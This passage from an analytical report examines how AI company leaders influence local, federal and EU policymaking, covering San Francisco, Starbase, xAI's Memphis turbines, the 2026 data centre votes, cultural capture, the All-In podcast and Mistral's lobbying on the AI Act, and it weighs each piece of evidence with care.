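These members were mostly doctors with consulting fees or grants, and they had far less at stake than a founder on the science council. They also voted in public on one company's product, where that company and its competitors have opposing interests. Opposing interests would also protect the council's advice on a proposal that divides the industry, such as the regulator that Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed and Zuckerberg and Huang opposed. That protection would be missing on a question such as whether states may regulate AI at all, because Brin, Zuckerberg,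 Huang and Andreessen would all gain from the same answer.

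## AI executives in city and regional government

Federal law has categories for advisers like Sacks and Huang, but city and county governments often have none for the executives who advise them. These governments decide where an AI company can build, how much pollution its generators may emit and how much local tax it pays.

### What local governments control

| Local power | What it decides for an AI company | Who can share or override it |
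|---|---|---|
| Land use | Whether a data centre or office can go on a site | State legislatures |
| Electricity | Connection to the grid and, where the city owns the utility, supply | State regulators, regional power suppliers |
| Water | Supply for cooling | State water agencies |
| Air permits | How many gas turbines or backup generators a site may run | State and federal environmental agencies |
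| Taxes | Property and business taxes, and exemptions from them | State law, local voters |
| Policing | Security around offices and staff | State and federal forces |
| City contracts | Whether city staff use the company's products | Procurement law |

Who holds these powers varies from place to place. In Memphis, Tennessee, the county health department issues air permits, while in most of the country a state agency does. Memphis owns its electricity utility, but the utility gets its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation.

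No American city tests advanced AI models before release, and none can order a company to withdraw one. Cities lack the staff for testing, and a model trained in one county is on sale everywhere else. A mayor who wanted to make a model safer would have to persuade the state or federal government to act.

### Sam Altman and Daniel Lurie's transition team

In November 2024 San Francisco elected as mayor Daniel Lurie, an heir to the Levi Strauss fortune who had never held elected office. Before taking over in January he named a transition team of seven co-chairs and three advisers, including Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI, which has its headquarters in the city. CBS News' *San Francisco Mayor-elect Daniel Lurie names OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* quoted Lurie as saying that the team's members had a record of "shaking up the status quo".

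Mission Local (2024) reported that the team would help Lurie write plans for his first 100 days, fill posts in his administration, and build relationships with city agencies and outside partners. Lurie did not say what each co-chair would do, but he told an interviewer that he would work with Altman to bring AI into city government.

The appointment was controversial because OpenAI, according to KQED's *SF's Next Mayor Wants the City to Lean Into AI* (2024), was lobbying City Hall for tax breaks that the outgoing mayor, London Breed, had refused. Lurie, the new mayor, said he had "never" spoken with Altman about the tax breaks. Worley-Ziegmann, a critic of Lurie, saw the appointment as a sign of how quickly he had turned to wealthy friends in technology.

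Jim Ross, a political consultant, told KQED that mayoral transitions are largely symbolic and that the people Lurie hired would matter more. Lurie's hiring supports this view, since he gave two of the co-chairs, Ned Segal and Paul Yep, senior jobs in the mayor's office, while Altman took no city post.

City ethics law barely applied to the co-chairs while they held only that role. San Francisco voters had revised the law in March 2024, changing the limits on gifts to officials, among other things. In *Proposition D*, a memorandum to elected officials, members of boards and commissions, and department heads, Chiu (2024) explained the changes as city attorney. Transition co-chairs do not hold any of these positions. They were advising a man who had not yet taken office, so they had no official decisions to step aside from.

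The public could learn more about Lurie's finances than about Altman's. Lurie had to declare his investments when he took office. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Experts say Blind Trust a Good Start, but Lurie Must be Careful* reports that he declared at least $8 million and placed it in a blind trust. Altman's role required no comparable public form, although he was also chairman of two nuclear energy companies. The city's lobbying law would not necessarily have covered Altman, because an executive who lobbies for their own employer generally has to register only after five contacts with city officers in a month.

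In July 2025, Lurie announced that about 30,000 city workers would get Microsoft's Copilot Chat, an assistant that ran on an OpenAI model. This is the city decision that comes closest to OpenAI's interests, and it fits what he had said about working with Altman. But the city got the tool at no extra cost through its existing Microsoft licence, and many large employers were doing the same. No tax break for OpenAI has come to light.

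Nobody has shown that Altman's place on the team changed a city decision. The evidence shows only that he had standing in the industry and access to Lurie, the incoming mayor. Lurie had campaigned on bringing technology companies back to the city, so he would probably have favoured AI firms without Altman's help. He also told KQED that guardrails on AI were necessary but were not "the job of the mayor of San Francisco", so an adviser would have had little AI oversight to weaken.

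### The calls about a federal deployment

In October 2025, AI leaders intervened in a federal decision about San Francisco. Trump was threatening to send the National Guard to the city, as he had to others run by Democrats. Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells AI agents, had encouraged him. According to San Francisco Public Press, Sacks echoed Benioff's call for troops, and Benioff apologised a week later.

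On Thursday 23 October, Trump announced that the "surge" planned for that Saturday would not go ahead. About 100 federal agents had reportedly already reached a Coast Guard base near the city. In a post quoted by NOTUS, he wrote that friends in the area, including Huang and Benioff, had phoned the night before, and that Lurie had "asked, very nicely" for a chance to turn the city round.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Pres. Trump cites calls from Salesforce's Benioff, NVIDIA's Huang* (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huang gave Trump Mayor Lurie's phone number and told him Lurie was eager to explain what he was doing. The *Journal* also reported a call from Altman, whose own account differs slightly. Altman said in January 2026 that he had spoken to administration officials the previous autumn, and had just done so again, to argue against a large immigration operation in San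 Francisco (Fortune, 2026).

This is better evidence of influence than exists for most private calls to a president, because Trump publicly gave the calls as his reason within hours. Other cities offer a rough comparison. The Independent noted that the White House had largely ignored local leaders' objections in Chicago, Los Angeles, Portland and Washington, D.C.

San Francisco differed from those cities in more than its executives. Lurie had avoided public fights with Trump since taking office, and Jason McDaniel, a political scientist at San Francisco State University, said in KTVU's *How Lurie convinced Trump not to send federal assets into SF* that the strategy seemed to be working. Lurie also spoke to Trump that night, and Chea and Weber (2025) reported that Trump backed off after talking to both the mayor and the business leaders. Huang's introduction may have mattered mainly because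 it connected Trump with a conciliatory mayor. Judges had also been obstructing deployments elsewhere that month, which made another one less attractive.

The decision had nothing to do with AI rules, and many residents who dislike AI companies probably welcomed it. It could still affect how the city treats those companies, because a mayor who has needed a chip company's chief executive to reach the president has a reason to stay on good terms with that executive. The risk is plausible, but no later decision by Lurie is known to have resulted from it.

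### Starbase

Musk has come closer than any other AI leader to running a city. On 3 May 2025, residents around the south Texas launch site of his rocket company, SpaceX, voted 212 to 6 to form a city called Starbase. Most of the voters worked for the company. The first mayor, Bobby Peden, was a SpaceX vice president, and the two commissioners who govern with him were current or former SpaceX employees. All three ran unopposed.

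Starbase became the company town of an AI developer on 2 February 2026, when SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI. The deal reportedly valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk said one purpose was to put data centres in orbit. SpaceX's Starship rockets, which would carry them, fly from Starbase.

Texas's conflict-of-interest rule for local officials has little effect in a city where two of the three members of the governing body work for SpaceX. Officials must normally declare a substantial interest in a business, such as getting more than a tenth of their income from it, and abstain from any vote that would specially affect it. But they need not abstain when a majority of the governing body declares a similar interest in the same matter. The two SpaceX employees form a majority, so they may lawfully vote on SpaceX's business once they have filed affidavits declaring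 their interest.

The city can set zoning, levy property tax and manage its roads. Within weeks of its creation, it warned some landowners that they could lose the right to keep using their property as they did under a proposed zoning plan. State law requires that wording in such notices, so the letter alone does not show that the city meant to push anyone out. That spring, SpaceX's supporters in the state legislature also tried to transfer control over closing the nearby public beach from the county to the city.

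The arrangement in Starbase is partly defensible, since few residents have no link to SpaceX, and a company that houses its own staff might reasonably provide their streets and services. But the people most exposed to the city's decisions are the remaining independent landowners and visitors to the beach, most of whom cannot vote there.

Even complete control of a city, as SpaceX has in Starbase, gives a company little influence over AI oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses SpaceX's launches, and the Federal Communications Commission would have to license its orbiting data centres. Starbase's commissioners have no say over how xAI trains or tests Grok. Control of the city does free SpaceX from a local government that might object to its building plans.

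### xAI's turbines in Memphis

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build a supercomputer, Colossus, in a disused appliance factory. xAI said it had the first version running in 122 days. Some city council members said they learned of the project only when the public did.

The grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and formaldehyde. The site is near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry around it.

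The county health department held that mobile turbines did not need a permit if they stayed for less than 364 days. Aerial photographs commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center in spring 2025 showed 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 421 megawatts. The city's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running. The center then released thermal images that showed 33 giving off heat.

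On 2 July 2025 the department issued a permit for 15 turbines, with a capacity of 247 megawatts, to run until January 2027. The permit limited emissions and required pollution controls. Air tests that the city paid for in June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they did not cover ozone, the main ingredient of smog. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency, in a national rule on gas turbines, rejected the idea that companies could avoid air permits by treating such turbines as temporary mobile equipment.

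xAI therefore ran its turbines for about a year without a permit that federal officials later said such equipment needed. The oversight that failed here was local, and the delay was valuable, because xAI was training Grok at the site while it tried to catch up with older rivals. An insistence on permits before the turbines started could have held the company up by months. Few decisions by any American government in 2024 had as direct an effect on the schedule of a leading AI developer.

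The failure is harder to attribute to Musk. The documented dealings were mostly between local officials and xAI's staff or the chamber of commerce. Musk's fame may have helped, but a poor city had strong reasons to welcome an investment of billions of dollars from anyone. The exemption for temporary engines was also unclear enough that a cautious official could have read it as the department did. The episode may have met the two-part definition of capture, since residents breathed the emissions and the company had pressed for speed, but there is little evidence that this pressure changed how the department read the law.

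xAI later put more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a state agency handles air permits. A company that can build in several places can choose among regulators, so each county has less power over it than the table of local powers suggests.

### What research finds about business people in local office

Researchers have studied business people who win local office far more than those who advise local officeholders. Patricia Kirkland's *Business owners and executives as politicians* (2021) covers 3,257 candidates for mayor in 263 American cities. Nearly 32 per cent of the mayors had been business owners or executives, the most common background.

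Kirkland compared candidates who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, as Szakonyi did in Russia, and found that mayors with business backgrounds shifted spending towards infrastructure and away from programmes that redistribute money to poorer residents.

An earlier version of the work, in *America's Mayors* (Kirkland 2017), gives the amounts in 2000 dollars for elections held between 1950 and 2007. A narrow win by a business executive cut annual spending on housing and community development by about $27 per resident, compared with average spending of $52, and raised spending on roads by about $90. Total spending and taxes did not change detectably, although fees may have risen. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95 per cent range for roads of about $5 to $175.

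Kirkland tested ten kinds of spending, so one significant result could easily have been luck, but she found two, both in the direction she had predicted, which is harder to dismiss. Party does not seem to explain the pattern. In the races where she knew both candidates' parties, the effects of electing an executive held up, and they looked different from the effects of electing a Republican. Wealth does not seem to explain it either, because *Mayoral Candidates, Social Class, and Representation in American Cities* (Kirkland 2020) found that electing an affluent mayor in a close race made little, if any, difference to city budgets.

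Beach and Jones (2016), in *Business as usual*, applied the same close-election method to city councils in California, using data on 14,232 candidates from 1995 to 2011. They used the occupations listed on ballots to identify candidates with business experience, who made up about 31 per cent of the total. Electing one of these candidates did not measurably change a city's spending, revenue, debt or unemployment, or how it provided services.

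The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A Californian council typically has five members and leaves the running of the city to a professional manager, so one member has much less power than a mayor often has elsewhere. Beach and Jones also counted roads and community development in a single category, public goods. If a business councillor moved money from housing to roads, as the mayors in Kirkland's study did, the total for that category would hardly change. Their estimate for overall spending is also imprecise, and is consistent with anything from a fall of about 11 per cent to a rise of about 6 per cent.

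Potrafke surveyed the wider literature in *The Economic Consequences of Businesspeople in Politics* and found a pattern closer to Kirkland's, with business politicians favouring roads, transport and other public investment. None of this work measures whether a politician's own company gained, which is the most important question when the politician is an AI company leader.

Property developers are a better comparison for AI executives, because their income depends on what a council approves. *When Developers Hold Office* (Ouasbaa, Solé-Ollé and Viladecans-Marsal, 2025) matched more than 30,000 Californian council candidates with building permits from 1995 to 2019. Where a developer, a category including home builders and estate agents, narrowly won a seat, the city approved 68 per cent more housing units during that term.

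The extra housing came mostly through case-by-case decisions. Council votes on discretionary zoning changes rose by 82 per cent, but the developers did not leave behind looser rules, and the effect faded after one term. The developers did not cast the deciding votes, so they must have persuaded colleagues. Ouasbaa and colleagues think the extra housing may be good for cities that are short of it, and their study does not show that developers approved their own projects.

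The same mechanism could plausibly work for data centres, which often need a zoning change, a power agreement and a tax deal for each site. An executive who knows how to get those approvals and sits on the body that grants them could speed up a project without changing any general rule. Altman had no such seat in San Francisco, and although Starbase's officials do have one, their colleagues already agree with them.

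### The 2026 votes on data centres

Voters, rather than councils, sometimes have the final say on a data centre site. In local elections on 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The measures included bans, caps on electricity use, and votes on zoning for particular sites and on agreements with developers (Redbud Consulting, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counts 46 results that limited data centres and one that favoured them from the start of 2026 to 13 November.

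Voters who opposed data centres had mostly local reasons. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reported concern about electricity bills, land use and local control across ten states. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasised pollution and the years of work by Black environmental organisers, whose complaints resemble those in Memphis.

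The industry's 40 losses in 41 votes overstate how unpopular data centres are nationally, because opponents collect signatures where they expect to win and places that welcome a project rarely vote on it. But the result is too lopsided for the industry to have been popular in the places that voted. Ouasbaa and colleagues found that voters did not punish developers who sat on councils at the next election. A referendum is different because voters can reject one project without removing anyone from office.

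In July 2026 the council of Clarksville, Arkansas, authorised up to $50 billion in bonds for one part of a data centre project and up to $5 billion for another, with agreements for payments in place of ordinary taxes. McCauley reports that just 425 signatures per measure were enough for residents to force a vote on both on 1 December. If voters reject the measures, that would block the financing but not construction.

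Friendship with a mayor gives an executive less influence over decisions that a few hundred residents can put to a public vote than over matters that rarely reach a ballot, such as a software contract, an air permit or a call to the president.

### How far local power reaches AI itself

Local governments can regulate how people use AI, within limits. In 2019 San Francisco barred its departments from using facial recognition, although voters later loosened the rules for the police. New York City has required independent bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. In August 2024 Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of websites that use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. Voters elect the city attorney separately from the mayor, so a seat on a mayor's transition team gives no one authority over such cases.

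Mayors can also take sides on state legislation. In 2024 Breed opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. This was months before Lurie appointed Altman, so a city's economic interest in its AI companies can be enough for a mayor to side with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but he had heard the same objections from many others, and there is no good evidence that Breed's influenced him.

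Local governments have the most influence over AI development through their decisions on data centre construction, but they base those decisions on concerns about noise, power, water and air. When one county refuses a site, the project usually moves to another. Refusals across enough of the country could slow the growth of computing power and the training of new models, whether or not voters had AI safety in mind, but they would slow careful developers as much as careless ones.

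A role in local government can help an AI leader build faster and more cheaply, but the leader can influence rules on model safety only through other officials. The most important public decision about OpenAI in San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie's first year concerned the restructuring of its for-profit business, and Lurie had no vote on it. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring, after obtaining commitments on who would oversee safety at the company.

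## Shared networks, expertise and the framing of AI policy

Altman's place on Lurie's transition team put him in touch with people who were about to run San Francisco, though it gave him no vote. Contacts like these can influence policy even when nobody asks for a favour. Officials learn much of what they know about AI from the people who build it, go to the same dinners and conferences, and may come to describe the problem in the same terms. Lobbying reports don't cover this kind of influence, and officials whose views change this way can honestly deny that anyone pressured them.

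### Cultural capture

The law professor James Kwak named this kind of influence "cultural capture" in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's volume on regulatory capture. He asked why American bank regulators had given the financial industry most of what it wanted in the two decades before the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Hopes of a well-paid job at a bank may explain some of this, but many officials seem to have sincerely believed that lightly regulated markets were good for the public. Kwak wanted to know how such a contested idea had won over whole agencies.

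He argues that officials are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social network. This can happen without the official gaining anything or noticing it.

Kwak illustrates group identity with a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. An executive introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors, but the person, who worked for the bank's existing federal regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak attributes this closeness partly to the revolving door between regulators and lobbying. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

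How officials see their job also affects how they judge proposals. An official who thinks the job is to keep the United States ahead of China will probably see a proposal for 90 days of testing as a delay, while one who thinks it is to prevent disasters will probably see it as a precaution. The Commerce Department's testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, but its current name includes "innovation" and not "safety". The change may affect who applies to work there and how they understand their job.

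Status can carry over from one subject to an unrelated one. Kwak cites a society in which great turtle hunters get a better hearing than others on public affairs. Bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of Nobel-winning economists. AI leaders have at least as much, and Hassabis himself shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on predicting the structure of proteins. That work has little to do with designing a regulator, but the prize probably gets his plan for one a more respectful hearing. Status can help a leader who wants stricter rules as much as one who wants lighter ones.

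Relationships influence people through ordinary good manners, because it is harder to act against someone you know and will meet again. In one case, officials influenced a critic this way. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote that a 2009 meeting at the Treasury, which gave its guests only cookies, had left him more sympathetic to the officials and "corrupted, a little".

In principle, relationships with officials could benefit anyone who meets them regularly, but companies have the money to keep doing so for years. In early 2011 the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which was writing new rules on derivatives, estimated that more than 90 per cent of its 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations. Access to senior politicians is similarly uneven in AI. Zuckerberg, for example, sat beside the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, an opportunity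 few critics of Meta get.

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when an issue is complicated and the agency has few people to work on it, because officials who cannot judge an argument judge the person making it instead. AI policy meets these conditions more fully than banking did.

His evidence is indirect. Much of it comes from experiments in which volunteers divided small sums of money. Attempts to replicate some of the other findings he cites, such as the effect on maths scores of reminding Asian American women of their ethnicity or sex, have had mixed results. A study of supermarket cashiers, who worked faster when a productive colleague could see them, is closer to ordinary working life, but like the other experiments it did not test regulators.

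Kwak also concedes that it is usually impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, since people have several reasons for what they believe and the industry's arguments are often plausible. This makes it a weak accusation against a particular official. Cultural influence also counts as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public. Other groups can gain influence in the same way. Kwak notes that people who join the Environmental Protection Agency tend to care about the environment, and that some critics say environmental groups have captured it. An AI agency staffed from safety research organisations could lean towards Anthropic for the same reason.

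### What technology founders believe

Ideas spread more easily when the people promoting them are sincere, and there is fairly good evidence that technology founders sincerely dislike regulation. In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, an industry database, for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). They received 691 responses (16 per cent) and analysed those from US citizens and residents.

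Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 8.8 per cent had supported Trump. They wanted higher taxes on the rich, and 82 per cent favoured universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. But 82 per cent thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted labour unions to have less influence. The table shows which of four statements came closest to their views, with political donors for comparison.

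| Government should... | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy for social programmes | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% |
| Tax the wealthy but not regulate tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% |
| Regulate tightly but not tax the wealthy | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% |

To test whether self-interest explained founders' views on regulation, Broockman and colleagues looked for cases where founders had nothing to gain. They asked some founders whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times, and others whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Ninety-three per cent thought Uber's practice was fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' was, while most Democrats in the general public thought the florists' was unfair. At Stanford, computer science students, who had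 no companies to protect yet, were also less keen on regulation than biology students.

Self-interest may still play a part. Founders were more likely to agree that regulation "does more harm than good" when the question named the technology industry, and less likely when it named banks or drug companies. But Democratic donors were also more hostile to regulation when the question named technology, and by a wider margin.

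The survey predates today's AI companies, and the typical respondent ran a start-up, so Altman's or Zuckerberg's views can't be inferred from it. Amodei and Hassabis have asked for more oversight than most of the surveyed founders would have liked. The survey's findings on party allegiance are also out of date for some of the richest technology leaders. In Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Malhotra asked whether the technology elite would try to change a party from within or leave it. By 2024 Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz had backed Trump.

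The attitude to regulation is probably the part that lasted. A founder who tells an official that a rule would do more harm than good probably believes it, which makes the claim more persuasive than a lobbyist's brief and harder to dismiss, though it may still be wrong.

### Industry arguments in the news

Agenda-setting, the channel that most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought relevant, works through the way people pose a question and doesn't require either side to say anything false. If the question is how to avoid falling behind China, supporters of any rule that takes time have to justify the delay. If the question is how to keep a dangerous model off the market, a company has to justify releasing it early.

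In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to record how often such arguments appear alongside other forms of industry influence. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, which include direct influence on policy, evasion of the law, and influence over public debate and research. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters and were published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from the researchers' own collection. The researchers judged that 49 of the 100 articles contained a narrative that served to justify capture. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. Governments repeated the industry's framing most often when the argument was about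 competitiveness.

Birhane and colleagues say their study is descriptive and does not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers also say they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The figure of 249 counts labels on news stories, not captured policies.

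The count itself needs to be read with care. Two people labelled each article separately, and before discussing their choices they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers had collected themselves but in 3 per cent of those from Reuters, which suggests that the researchers, who study capture, had saved stories that showed it.

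The labels also assume part of the conclusion. Private meetings and lobbying count as mechanisms of capture on this list whether or not the resulting policy harmed anyone. Treating "regulation stifles innovation" as an excuse for capture assumes the claim is false, but some regulation does slow useful products. The study is better evidence that these arguments were circulating, and that governments used them too, than that companies introduced them.

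### The All-In podcast and US policy in 2026

The investors Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg host *All-In*, a weekly podcast on business, technology and politics, and as a group have unusually close ties to the Trump administration. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described a network that supplied the White House with both ideas and people. Sacks and Friedberg sit on the president's science council, and Palihapitiya was mentioned in September 2026 as a possible AI czar, a new post. Brad Gerstner, an investor who often fills in on the show, helped conceive Trump Accounts, a federal savings scheme for children. Calacanis often criticises Trump, but his criticism concerns Iran and inflation.

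In early September, warnings from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, caused alarm in Washington. The hosts devoted much of their next episode to the argument that the reaction was an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Three days later, Trump phoned Jensen Huang during Huang's on-stage interview at the podcast's annual summit. Huang took the call in front of the audience, which gave the president a raucous reception as he dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax".

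Sacks also told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic". He suggested that Coxon's resignation itself had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He wanted to discipline AI companies through product liability, meaning lawsuits after harm has occurred, instead of requiring officials to approve models beforehand (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

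All three of Kwak's routes are present here. The president and the hosts share political allies, he admires successful businesspeople, and he takes their calls and makes his own. Within days of the episode, he was using much the same language as the hosts when speaking to their audience, without anyone needing to ask him for anything.

It's less clear who persuaded whom. Trump already disliked regulation, and he may spend time with these investors because they agree with him. White House spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that Trump listens to "a variety of opinions" and that his open communication with technology leaders has helped widen America's lead. Amodei's invitation to the White House lunch later that month somewhat supports the first claim.

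The administration has also departed from the hosts' hands-off line. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, an analyst who favours light regulation, who saw a "vibe shift" in June towards "taking down Anthropic". Group identity explains this better than a general belief in leaving AI companies alone, since Anthropic's leaders are outsiders to this circle and its regular targets. But the circle did not get everything it might have wanted, because Trump gave the AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, a lawyer, and not to Palihapitiya.

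The framing of AI policy may have had more effect than any single appointment. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, wrote on 22 September that the administration's usual defence was that the leading laboratories could police themselves. A week later, Trump signed an accord that asked them to do so. Once officials had accepted that premise, the discussion was about which controls companies should adopt, and no longer about whether anyone outside the companies should be able to enforce them.

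Basu also reports that some people inside AI laboratories fear that warnings about catastrophic risk will come to look like opposition to Trump. If that happens, officials could reject evidence about a dangerous model because of who brought it. Democrats could likewise reject accurate claims about the cost of a rule because they came from industry.

### Cédric O, Mistral and the EU AI Act

Discussion of the revolving door usually concerns money, because an official who hopes for a job may go easy on a future employer. Kwak argues that people also take friendships and assumptions with them when they move, so the revolving door can influence officials who never intend to use it. Birhane and colleagues found ten revolving-door cases in the articles they studied: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Both American parties have such ties. Duran (2026), in *Will Democrats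 bail out the billionaires?*, a hostile commentary on the industry, points to relatives and former staff of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, at OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic. These ties do not show that Schumer changed his position on anything.

Birhane and colleagues name Cédric O as their French example. He was treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign and then France's secretary of state for digital affairs from 2019 to 2022. The European Commission proposed the AI Act while he was in office. In 2023 he became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a new Paris company that develops AI models. France's ethics authority had restricted him from lobbying his former government colleagues for three years.

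That June he signed an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the European Parliament's version of the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Mistral argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the underlying models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy made a similar proposal, under which developers of general-purpose models would follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, instead of the binding duties that the Parliament wanted.

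Mistral argued that strict rules on models would favour American companies, which could afford to comply, and that Mistral was Europe's chance to have an AI developer of its own. This framing suited the French government well, and a minister could adopt it without receiving any favour from O. French press reports valued his shares, which had cost him less than €200, at about €23 million by December 2023, so he had a financial interest in the outcome. O denied any conflict of interest. The officials who agreed with him did not own the shares, and were plausibly influenced instead by acquaintance with a former colleague and a shared belief in national industry.

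There is no public record of a conversation in which O changed the French position, and France had its own reasons for that position, since Macron had wanted French technology champions for years. Germany also had an AI start-up to protect, Aleph Alpha, and O had no such history with the German and Italian governments. It is quite possible that France would have taken the same position if he had never joined Mistral.

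The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The December 2023 deal kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most powerful and some exemptions for open-source developers. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was also investing €15 million in the company. Some members of the European Parliament who had listened to the argument about European independence complained that it had misled them. The investment was small and Mistral stayed under French control, but the episode shows that a framing can influence policymakers before anyone has tested it.

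### Do regulators need the companies' expertise?

Company leaders who advise government from outside can cite their expertise to justify their influence, as can officials who come from the industry. Only the developer knows how it trained a model, what the model did in internal tests and what the next one may be able to do, so a regulator who avoided company staff for fear of cultural capture would write worse rules.

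*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies contribute when they advise the US government in writing. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

Companies cited less evidence in their comments than any group except individual members of the public. Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies, which relied mainly on websites. Tran and colleagues remark that this fits badly with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

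Companies did not cite their own work more than others did, contrary to another of the researchers' expectations. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations. Sixty-four per cent of companies' self-citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

These results weaken the claim that companies are the main source of published evidence on AI. They do much less to weaken the claim that companies hold unpublished evidence, because a firm describing its own unreleased model has nothing to cite. The websites category can also include technical reports, which AI developers often use to publish their safety tests. Tran and colleagues did not examine what the websites contained. They also could not measure whether any comment changed a regulator's mind, since many of the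 proposals had not led to rules.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared more than 30 federal rules for other industries, from 1994 to 2001, with almost 1,700 comments on the drafts. Agencies tended to change final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, and did not appear to do so for other groups. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

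Earlier studies had found little sign of disproportionate business influence. Tran and colleagues cite a newer analysis by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which complicates the question further. It found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love thinks agencies often cite comments to protect themselves in court, particularly when they reject advice from well-resourced groups.

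If the older pattern holds for AI, the two sets of findings are hard to reconcile with the argument from expertise, because companies would be getting more changes to rules while supplying less documented evidence. Status and familiarity could explain this, as Kwak would expect, but so could more ordinary causes, such as companies' knowledge of what a rule will cost them and their ability to threaten lawsuits. Nobody has yet compared AI comments with final AI rules in a way that would separate these explanations. Much US policy on AI also bypasses public comment, and researchers have no docket to study when companies influence policy through phone calls to the president.

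The argument from expertise also justifies less than the people who make it tend to claim. A developer may be the only source on what its model can do, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept or how to weigh that risk against competition with China. An official can accept a developer's advice on capabilities and look elsewhere for advice on those questions, if there are staff with the time to tell the two apart.

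Officials depend on AI companies partly because of policy. An agency that tests models itself relies less on what the developer tells it, so when Trump cut the proposed review period for new models from 90 days to 30, he also left officials more dependent on the companies' own accounts.

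## Effects on AI laws, enforcement and the independence of overseers

Trump's cut from 90 days to 30 is unusual because the public can compare both versions of the rule. The public can also compare versions of state AI laws, because legislatures publish successive drafts of their bills. Changes in enforcement are harder to see because agencies seldom announce the cases they decide not to bring. The same is true of changes at testing bodies, which can lose independence without any change in the law.

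Each case below gets one of three ratings. Influence is shown where there is good evidence that an AI leader or their company asked for something and that officials acted on the request. It is plausible where the outcome resembles what they asked for but other causes could explain it equally well. It is unsupported where no evidence connects the two. Shown influence counts as capture only if the result harmed the public.

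### California's SB 1047

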